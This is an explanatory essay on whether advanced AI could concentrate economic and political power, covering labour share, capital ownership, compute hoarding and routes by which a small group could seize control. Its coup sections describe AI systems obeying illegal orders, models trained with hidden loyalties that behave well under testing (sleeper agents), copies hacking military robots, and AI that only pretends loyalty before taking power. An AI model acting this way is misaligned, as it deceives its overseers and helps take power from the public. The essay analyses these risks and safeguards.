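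Suppose a bookkeeper's job can be done with ten units of compute, and a unit rents for $3,000 a year. Her employer will pay her at most $30,000. If better software does the job with five units, the limit falls to $15,000, unless the rent on compute goes up. It might well go up, because a unit that does more work is worth more to other users. Restrepo thinks people may keep some jobs that economic growth does not depend on, but the same limit applies to their pay.

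The labour share still falls towards zero as the supply of compute grows. In a country with 100 million workers and enough compute to do the work of another 100 million, the workers get half of all income if each earns as much as the compute that could replace her. Once there is enough compute to do the work of 9.9 billion people, the workers' share falls to 1%, even if each earns as much as before, and a general strike would cut output by 1%.

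Whether people could live on such wages depends on the price of compute. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi quotes Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if a model did everything he does, but better, faster and for less than he spends on food. The theory doesn't rule this out, and if it happened, people would need income from something other than work.

### Would the owners get everything?

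In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, machines needed workers to operate them, so as rich people built up capital, each extra machine earned less and workers became more valuable. This kept inequality from compounding. If robots can operate the machines, extra capital no longer has these effects.

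Trammell and Patel expect almost all income to go to capital eventually, and then ever more of it to the people who start richest and save most. Work would no longer give anyone a way to catch up, so a family that spent its fortune might never recover. Large investors would also keep their access to fast-growing private companies, which most people can't buy into. Such companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

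Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share will rise but doubts that it will approach 100%. Investors would have to find it worthwhile to keep adding capital forever, but AI equipment goes out of date quickly. If a chip loses 30% of its value in a year and investors want a 3% return on top, it has to earn 33% a year. Investors stop adding to total capital once the next chip would earn less than that. Capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

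In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return on capital starts at 40% and falls towards 16% as capital accumulates. Investors who needed a 33% return would stop adding capital at about two units per worker, and labour would still get just over half of all income. Better technology could raise the return again, so this doesn't prove that workers are safe. But easy substitution alone isn't enough to produce Trammell and Patel's result.

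Other critics think the essay is wrong about who would own the capital. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in the comments that AI systems would probably end up with most of it, because they would spot new investments before people did. Zvi makes a similar point and adds that property rights have often failed to survive much smaller changes. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, replying in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd to imagine such capable machines still obeying the property law of 2025. If these critics are right, today's shareholders could lose out along with everyone else, and the result would be neither abundance for all nor rule by a few people.

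### Who owns the capital now?

A falling labour share would matter much less if everybody owned a similar amount of capital, but ownership is unequal. The richest 10% of American households hold almost three quarters of all wealth and the top 1% hold about a third, while the poorer half holds 2%, according to figures that Barr cited and 方 reports.

Shares in companies are more concentrated still. Trammell and Patel give the distribution of publicly traded shares among American households in 2023:

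| Households | Portion of shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

On average, a household in the top 1% owns about 2,700 times as much in shares as one in the poorest half. Poorer families have about half of their wealth in property, usually their own home. Trammell and Patel don't expect ordinary houses to gain much value from automation, because houses aren't used to make robots or run data centres.

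We can apply these figures to the earlier example if we assume, generously, that everyone earns the same wage and that households receive capital income in proportion to their shareholdings. When capital per worker rises from 1 to 100, the income of the poorest half rises fivefold, but their share of total income falls from about 30% to 7%, while that of the top 1% rises from 22% to 47%. Judging only by their own income, the poorest half would probably call this abundance, but they would also have lost most of their economic weight.

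People outside the United States may do worse. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones because their many workers became much more productive once they got modern equipment. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop when robots can do the work, since companies would have less reason to build factories where wages are low. Countries with oil or minerals have something else to sell, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

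### What can the money buy?

Income inequality leads to unequal power only if money can buy political results. Paul Graham, a technology investor whom Zvi quotes, says he used to be able to claim that tech billionaires did not tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy news media to promote their views. He now thinks some have done all of these things, though most have not.

Research on whether the rich control American policy is mixed. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policies between 1981 and 2002 with what middle-income and rich people wanted. It found that the wishes of middle-income people made almost no difference after controlling for the views of the rich and of organised interest groups. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalysed the same data and found that middle-income and rich people agreed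 about 90% of the time. When they disagreed, the rich got their way in 53% of cases, which is an advantage but far from unchecked control.

Voters also still have some influence over AI itself. Reuters reports that the results of the November 2026 midterm elections depended partly on a backlash against the rapid AI build-out.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI will make it easier to get results with money. A billionaire who wants to change a law today has to find good lawyers, writers and organisers. Talent is hard to recognise, and many talented people have goals of their own or would refuse the job. If AI were as good as the best people, she could run as many copies as she could pay for. The essay also points out that talented people without money can now become powerful by starting companies or movements. If their talent were no longer scarce, the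 present ranking of rich and poor might become permanent.

A rival billionaire could buy the same AI lawyers, so some of this spending would cancel out. People who could not afford such help would not benefit from that. How much they would lose depends on whether they could still outvote the rich and whether officials would respect the result. If the leverage argument is right, officials might not respect it once the state could run without its citizens.

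Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, arguing that people may keep power by being able to destroy things even if nobody needs them to produce anything. For example, AI may let many people make biological weapons, and that threat could force the rich to listen. Kulveit convincingly replies that a pandemic kills people but does little harm to a state that runs on computers, so the threat would weaken as the state came to rely on machines. And if the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to watch or shrink a population that could carry it out.

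### Can taxes or wider ownership break the link?

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive global tax on capital. They think a democracy would find redistribution easier after full automation, since it would no longer have to reward people for hard work. Voters also tend to resent inherited fortunes more than high salaries.

One difficulty is that owners can move their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new money into the one with lower taxes. At an interest rate of 5%, the amount there would double in about ten years, and at 100% it would double in one. The country that attracted the most capital might grow so fast that the others could not put pressure on it.

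Albrecht objects that a capital tax can hurt the people it is meant to help, even if every country adopts it. If investors require a certain return after tax, they will invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to cover the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

The example with an elasticity of 2 shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the economy has 100 units of capital per worker, capital earns 18.4%, and investors will not accept a lower return after tax. The government takes 20% of capital income and gives it to workers. At first each worker's income rises from 2.76 to 6.44. In the long run, however, investors let the capital shrink to about 12 units per worker, and each worker's income falls to 1.72 including the transfer, 38% less than before the tax.

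Yet the same tax makes incomes far more equal. Owners' total income was 6.7 times that of workers before the tax and is about 1.25 times afterwards. The tax fails badly at raising living standards, but it might still be worth having if the aim is to stop a few owners from dominating politics. The example also makes an assumption unfavourable to the tax, that investors will not accept even a slightly lower return.

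Some economists would tax spending instead. Tom Holden, whom Zvi quotes, argues that what people consume matters more than what they own, and that taking capital from investors harms growth. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving. But it would not change who owns the capital, so it would barely affect a very rich person who spent little and used her companies to influence the government.

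As Zvi points out, all these taxes work only if somebody can still make the owners pay them. If people without capital had no power over the government, he would call the payments charity.

Wider ownership would give people an income that did not depend on an annual vote. Trammell and Patel suggest grants of capital to children, heavier taxes on large inheritances, and rules that make it easier for small investors to pool their savings and buy into fast-growing companies. The amounts would have to be large. In the example with 100 units of capital per worker, the poorest half of households would need to own about 27% of all capital to keep their initial 30% of income. In 2023 the poorest half owned 1% of shares. The government might also have to stop people from selling what it gave them, because those who sold their shares could not replace them by saving from their wages.

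In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers and artists should bargain together over the use of their work in AI systems. They could then withhold new material from a company that refused to pay, much as a union withholds labour. This would give them some leverage, but only while AI companies needed new material from people.

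Owning shares is also different from controlling a company. People who save through a fund usually let its managers vote on their behalf. The founders of Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, hold shares with extra votes and can outvote all the other shareholders. A government could buy half of such a company for its citizens and pay them half of the company's dividends without gaining any say over what the company's AI systems did or who could use them.

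## Can hoarding computing power keep a leader ahead?

An AI company that answers to nobody is more dangerous if no rival can catch up with it. Most accounts of how AI might concentrate power assume that somebody gets ahead and stays ahead, and computing power is the most obvious thing that could keep them there.

People use "hoarding" to mean owning most of the compute, reserving chips, memory and electricity years in advance, or keeping the strongest models for internal use. A company can do one of these without the others. Google owns more compute than anyone else but rents much of it out, some of it to competitors. Anthropic owns very little but has contracted for a vast amount.

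### Who owns compute and who uses it

The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI chip) that could do the same amount of calculation. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of them, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rented abroad.

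The buying has continued since then. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reports that analysts and companies expected another $745 billion of spending in 2026.

Many of the companies that build the best models rent their chips from the companies above. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
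|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running then, so others held more than half of the world's compute. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) probably used much of the rest.

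OpenAI's share was about 11%. If OpenAI had built a much stronger model and everyone else had run the previous one on all the remaining chips, there would have been about eight copies of the old model for each copy of the new one. By the force argument, OpenAI could have overpowered everyone else only if each new copy could match more than eight old ones.

Compute is much more concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

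### Reserving it years ahead

Anthropic had to publish its contracts when it applied to sell shares to the public. They commit it to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute, running as late as 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

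Much of the computing power Anthropic has reserved is not available yet. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion in leases that had not started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Some of its power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

Newcomers can get only the capacity that contracts like these leave over. Amazon's cloud business has no AI capacity left to sell until some time in 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. Electricity is also short in some places. Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial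 Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes delays to new housing in parts of London where data centres compete with homes for grid connections.

These compute reservations could also hurt Anthropic. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but its own payments are fixed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If demand fell, it might have to rent out the capacity or renegotiate, and rivals could then buy some of it cheaply.

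### Keeping the best models inside

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI split its compute about evenly between these two uses in 2025.

These figures don't show that either company is keeping its best model to itself. Research spending includes the cost of training models that customers will soon be able to use, and the published totals don't separate this from the cost of running stronger, unreleased models in-house. A company may also hold a model back for reasons unrelated to its rivals. OpenAI, for example, cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, one of several setbacks listed in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026).

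Anthropic could hardly stop selling its models, because its revenue was reportedly running at about $45 billion a year in May, well below the $70.7 billion in bills due in the year from September. But it could use each new model internally for some months while customers paid for the previous one. That would speed up its research and deny competitors a chance to copy the new model, at a fairly modest cost in lost sales.

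### Exclusion or heavy demand?

The clearest case of exclusion is a government rule meant to deny compute to particular users. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that on 16 November 2026 the United States announced the rule, which stops overseas data centres with advanced AI chips from serving companies based in China.

There is much less evidence that companies buy compute to keep it from one another. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. At that higher price, a university with a fixed budget would get 23% less computing. But both companies had rapidly growing numbers of paying users, so they may have driven up the price by buying compute to serve those users, not to keep it from rivals.

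A company that wanted to deny its rivals computing power would leave chips idle or refuse to rent them out. In several large deals in 2026, companies instead agreed to supply their competitors. SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic one whole data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. The first has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI had been using. Google sells competitors access to its own chips, called TPUs. According to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI plans to buy them, and about $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on them. Hoarding chips is also expensive because they go out of date quickly. Hoarding electricity might work better, since an unused site or grid connection costs much less to hold.

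A start-up that can't get chips until 2028 is harmed just as much if nobody meant to exclude it. Whether supply can grow matters more than intent. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a buyer who took every chip made this year and none in the next two would own only about 10% of the compute made over the three years. Hoarding therefore requires buying most of a growing supply every year.

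Manufacturers are responding to the shortage. Klein (2026) finds in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that investment is rising further up the supply chain because processors and memory are scarce. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that deliveries of Google's TPUs came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI's entire estimated fleet nine months earlier.

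### A loop between compute and money

The strongest reason to think a leader could keep buying most of the supply is that compute helps to pay for itself. A company with more compute can train better models, which attract more customers, and it can spend the revenue on more compute. Marciniak calls this a cumulative advantage and thinks it favours companies that can reserve scarce capacity years ahead. AI that can do AI research adds a second feedback loop, since a company with more chips can run more artificial researchers and experiments, and so improve its models faster.

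Small computers spread in the 1970s because they were cheap enough for individuals to own. As Windows on Theory points out, AI systems have been getting bigger and more expensive instead.

Whether these loops increase a lead depends on their strength. Imagine two firms that share all the compute, with 60% for the leader and 40% for the follower. The leader has 1.5 times as much. In each round, which might be a year or one generation of models, the firms use their compute to improve their models, earn money and buy the next round's compute. Suppose this raises the ratio between them to the power g. After n rounds the ratio is

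1.5^(gⁿ)

The leader's percentage of the compute then changes as follows:

| Round | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| 5 | 53% | 60% | 73% |
| 10 | 51% | 60% | 92% |

With g = 1.2, a modest lead becomes near-total control. With g = 0.8, the firms end up almost equal, at about 51/49, even though the leader has more compute in every round. Compute brings in money and money buys compute in both cases, so an argument that a lead will turn into control must also show that the advantage grows with each round.

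Even with g = 1.2, the original leader could lose. Suppose the follower discovers a method that lets it do as much with one chip as it used to do with six. At any time up to the eighth round, this would put the follower ahead, and its new effective lead would then compound. By the tenth round the leader has more than twelve times as much compute, so the same discovery would come too late.

### Do returns to scale favour the leader?

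A leading American lab may have about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' AI systems were equally capable. The gain is smaller than 3.5-fold because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The American lab's 3.5-fold edge in compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast (3.5^0.51 ≈ 1.9), so g would be only about 0.5 if the money it brought in rose in proportion to research speed. To keep its edge, the lab would have to turn that faster research into 3.5 times as much spending on compute. That is possible if customers strongly prefer the best model. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of demand for coding and other long tasks. But customers who switch this readily could also leave for a rival's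 better model.

However, a speed advantage accumulates. If the slower lab makes its software six times as efficient in a year, a lab working 1.9 times as fast would make a thirtyfold gain and finish the year five times as efficient as its rival. Modest returns to scale could therefore produce a growing lead, as long as the slower lab learned nothing from the faster one.

OpenAI and Anthropic provide a rough test because, on Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had 59% of their combined compute at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had 41%. Anthropic had been catching up. Its annual bill for rented compute was just over 40% of OpenAI's in 2024 and 2025, but by the end of 2025 it had around 70% of OpenAI's capacity. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index of general capabilities, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic apparently did so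 with less compute, since OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

This is only one pair of companies over a short period, and investors paid for much of the compute, so the results don't measure g. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a 60/40 lead is already secure. Google, another counterexample, owns a quarter of the world's compute, yet in May Epoch AI judged its AI lab to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding tasks that AI agents carry out on their own.

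The evidence for increasing returns is better when the leading labs are compared with everyone else. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year, while the world total has been tripling. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates continued, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

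The leading labs probably couldn't keep quadrupling their compute. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Once the labs used most of the available compute, their own compute could grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep up their pace, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

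The leading AI developers seem to be pulling away from the rest while still overtaking one another. If that continued, several companies would share control of advanced AI. This would be a serious concentration of power, but it would fall between the model's two outcomes, in the middle ground the model treats as unlikely.

### How rivals catch up

Better methods reduce the compute needed to build a model of a given quality. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a factor of about six. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader's present model in about two years at the slower rate, or about fifteen months at the faster one. By then the leader would have a better model, but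 the follower would have one that matched the best in the world a year or two earlier.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its top speed could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Several companies in the table above could afford many such runs.

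Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, and in 2024 experiments used more of OpenAI's research compute than final training runs did. The leader can run the most experiments, so it may discover most of the new methods. Whether algorithmic progress helps or harms the leader depends mainly on how long it can keep those methods secret.

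So far, much of what leading labs have developed has leaked or been copied, in part through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Dan Wang writes in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that American labs lead Chinese ones by only six to nine months, although the United States has about seven times as much compute. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, then make similar abilities available to everyone. In an experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each.

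The gap could grow as companies and governments try to stop the copying. American labs are cracking down on distillation while the US government restricts access to chips, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. The surest way to prevent distillation is to keep a new model inside the company, because outsiders can't train on answers they never see, but the model could still be stolen. Parrack warns that the leading labs are not on course to secure their models against a determined state, and that theft could wipe out much of the American lead overnight.

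A rival state can also try to build its own supply of chips, but China is far behind. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. China's computing power therefore depends heavily on what the United States will sell it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all exports of AI chips and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A chip, the advantage would fall below four to one.

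### Weights without hardware

Open-weight models offer limited protection against a leader that hoards computing power, because anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. DeepSeek publishes its models, but Lim describes reports from China in November 2026 that it had begun to ration its own free service to save compute, cutting off long conversations and limiting daily use.

Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Even if China copied the best American models, the United States could run about nine times as many artificial workers, in business or in the armed forces. The ratio could be higher for the compute left over after research. Suppose China has one unit and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States would then have 8.5 units left to run its models and China would have 0.5, a ratio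 of 17 to 1.

People can rent hardware. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. A hospital in Kenya could use a Chinese model on chips in an American company's data centre, and neither the hospital nor the model's developer would need to own any. But the data centre's owner could raise the price or end the contract, and the American government could forbid the service. Open weights protect users if a developer withdraws its model, but not if whoever controls the chips cuts off access.

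### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

A lead that rivals would normally erase in nine months could matter if the leader used those months to gain something more lasting. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to do this. A company or country could buy up rare minerals or the best sites for power stations before others saw their value. It could build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear, and challenge others to remove them. It could also file huge numbers of patents or use its temporary influence to write regulations in its own favor.

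They also show how a lead can widen when neither side has any special advantage. In their example, two economies follow the same growth curve, but one is further along it. If growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time, the richer economy stays the same number of times larger. If growth keeps speeding up, the ratio between them grows. In one version the economies have sizes

A = e^((t+1)²) and B = e^(t²)

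so A is e^(2t+1) times as large as B. It is about 20 times as large at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2, although B is never more than one unit of time behind. Growth can't speed up forever, because energy and materials are limited, but B could be helpless long before A reached those limits.

The value of a nine-month lead therefore depends on how fast AI makes the physical economy grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider automated factories that double in number about every two and a half years. At that rate, a nine-month lead would make the leader's industry about 23% larger than its rival's. They also calculate that a robot might earn back its price in six months. If the stock of robots doubled that often, the same lead would give the leader 2.8 times as many robots as its rival, which might be enough to win a war.

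Chips alone are a poor basis for permanent dominance because each generation soon replaces the last. Land, power stations and favourable laws last much longer. Anthropic's twenty-year power contracts, for example, are ordinary business deals, but they will outlast several generations of the chips they power. As long as governments are stronger than the leader, they can cancel patents, refuse exclusive rights and break up companies.

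MacAskill and Moorhouse would try to keep a lead from becoming permanent by spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and by making sure many parties keep access to the best AI. The United States has received 72% of recent compute, so other democracies would need much more of their own before they could run advanced AI without American permission.

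## How likely is it that a small group takes control?

A group with a big lead in AI would still have to get past soldiers, officials, courts, competitors and voters to take control of a country. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the LessWrong writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. To judge this estimate, we need to know how such a group could take control and what might stop it.

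### Seizing power from the inside

Coups have always needed people willing to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need once it surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies. They also think that even an established democracy could fall.

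One danger is AI that is too obedient to an institution's leaders. Forethought imagines an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival country is rising. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides what they should do when the two conflict. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out, so a coup could happen even if nobody was planning one when the army bought them.

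A chief executive could also make an AI system secretly loyal to her. Suppose she has already replaced her engineers with AI that follows her orders. She tells it to build this loyalty into the next model, and each model does the same to its successor, until one controls military robots. Testers might not notice the loyalty, because the model would behave well until she needed it. Researchers have built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

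Finally, a few people might keep the most powerful AI for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system that used no more computation than a human brain. An executive with sole access could have the copies design weapons, with no human staff to raise the alarm, or hack the army's existing robots. She might not have to defeat the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other units from intervening.

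Forethought gives no overall probability that a small group takes control, but it thinks good safeguards could make the risk very low. For example, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Outside experts could audit models for hidden loyalties. But Forethought admits that a leader who wants more power may be able to remove some of these safeguards first.

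A successful coup would also give the plotters control of only one country. Forethought argues that the country with the best AI, currently the United States, might become so dominant that whoever ruled it could dictate to everyone else, but this adds another uncertain step on the path to global control.

### Gaining control without a coup

Hadshar's profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours adds two slower processes. A few people could become so rich that they can influence or bypass existing institutions. Other people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

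The profile illustrates this with an invented company called Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds an AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government is afraid of China, so it puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the council's economic models predict disaster and the attempt fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council openly, but they don't need to because their systems already shape every major decision.

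In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which American elections continue and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Most people go along with this because they are getting richer. She says that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and may not constrain organisations that run vast numbers of fast AI workers.

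These slow routes fit the two-outcome model badly. In Hadshar's example, the public gets much of the abundance but loses its power. There is also no obvious moment when control passes to the oligarchs, so the country could remain partway through this shift for many years, or permanently.

AI may also make it harder for a small group to take control. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, finds that it helps authoritarian leaders act faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. 80,000 Hours says that competition could give everyone access to very capable models, and that governments could use AI to find out what their citizens want.

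### Why plotters need other people, and how AI changes that

A plot that needs many people is hard to keep secret. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 1,000 participants, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI could do the work of 980 of them, leaving only 20 participants, that chance would rise to 82%.

Real people do not decide independently, so the example exaggerates how much protection large numbers give. A soldier who expects a coup to succeed has good reason to join it or stay out of the way. AI systems are even less independent. A million copies of one model may all obey an illegal order, or all refuse it if their developers trained them well. The outcome then depends heavily on the few people who control the training.

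Rulers also have reason to fear talented subordinates. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) points out that the general who wins wars is also best placed to stage a coup. Dictators therefore tend to promote loyal but mediocre people, and their states govern badly. In work with Bruce Schneier, he argues that dictators can address this problem by using AI to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them. An AI system can notice when the spending habits or appointments of an official in the provinces change, so the ruler depends less on human informers, who may have their own reasons to lie.

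AI that monitors officials can be much less advanced than AI that replaces them, so existing dictatorships could become more secure long before anyone builds a superintelligence. A ruler who replaced officials with AI would still depend on the people who train, update and repair it, and any of them could be as dangerous to the ruler as a talented general. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, also argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

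### Can governments and rivals stop a company?

Only about 8 percentage points of the 23% estimate come from routes that involve a company leader and no head of government. According to nonplus, this is mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see that the company is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

American oversight is still weak. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by mid-October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting and ordered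 work on an incident-reporting system. By then, eight state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. Officials can therefore take an AI company to court, but that doesn't show they could find a hidden loyalty in a model.

The AI industry's political spending has not let it do as it likes so far. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin report that it received no new donations in the quarter before the November 2026 elections, while groups that favour AI safety became major funders.

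A government could lose its advantage quickly if AI began to speed up AI research. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The police and the army might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI. Alternatively, the company could keep its AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

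To prevent this, Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would have to check that the companies complied. She also considers keeping several companies level with one another, but a closer race would leave each of them less time to make its AI safe.

A reader, Linch, replied that a full or partial government takeover of AI companies is much more likely. In that case the president's staff might decide what goals the models have and who can use them. This would make a coup by a company less likely but remove one of the checks on the president.

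The same reasoning may explain why heads of government are involved in most of the estimated 23% risk. One of the two largest routes is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, which would combine the company's AI with the government's army and legal authority. The alliance also removes the main obstacle to a company taking power, because the government that should be overseeing the company is helping it. The other large route is for an autocracy to overtake the democracies in AI. Its ruler has already overcome the courts and voters at home and would mainly have to defeat other countries.

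### How much weight can the 23% bear?

The estimate combines direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses, about smaller steps. Dividing a route into steps can expose contradictions in a forecaster's thinking, but it adds no outside evidence, and small errors multiply. If a route has four steps and each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the whole route has a 6% chance. Raising each step to 60% raises the total to 13%, so nonplus's wide ranges are unsurprising. The post first appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it is not much of an independent check on Forethought's earlier work.

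The 23% is also a conditional probability. To find the overall chance, we have to multiply it by the chance of superintelligence this century, and then by the chance that somebody solves alignment if superintelligence arrives. The first two columns here are illustrations, not forecasts:

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if so | Control by fewer than 25 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
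| 90% | 60% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 20% |

A high number in the first column is easy to defend. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and progress has been fast since then. The chance of solving alignment is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it.

These totals are slightly too low, because a small group could also take control in other circumstances. Forethought points out that someone might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and lose power to it later. If the chance of lasting control by a small group were 5% in all the cases the estimate leaves out, the middle row would rise from 12% to about 15%.

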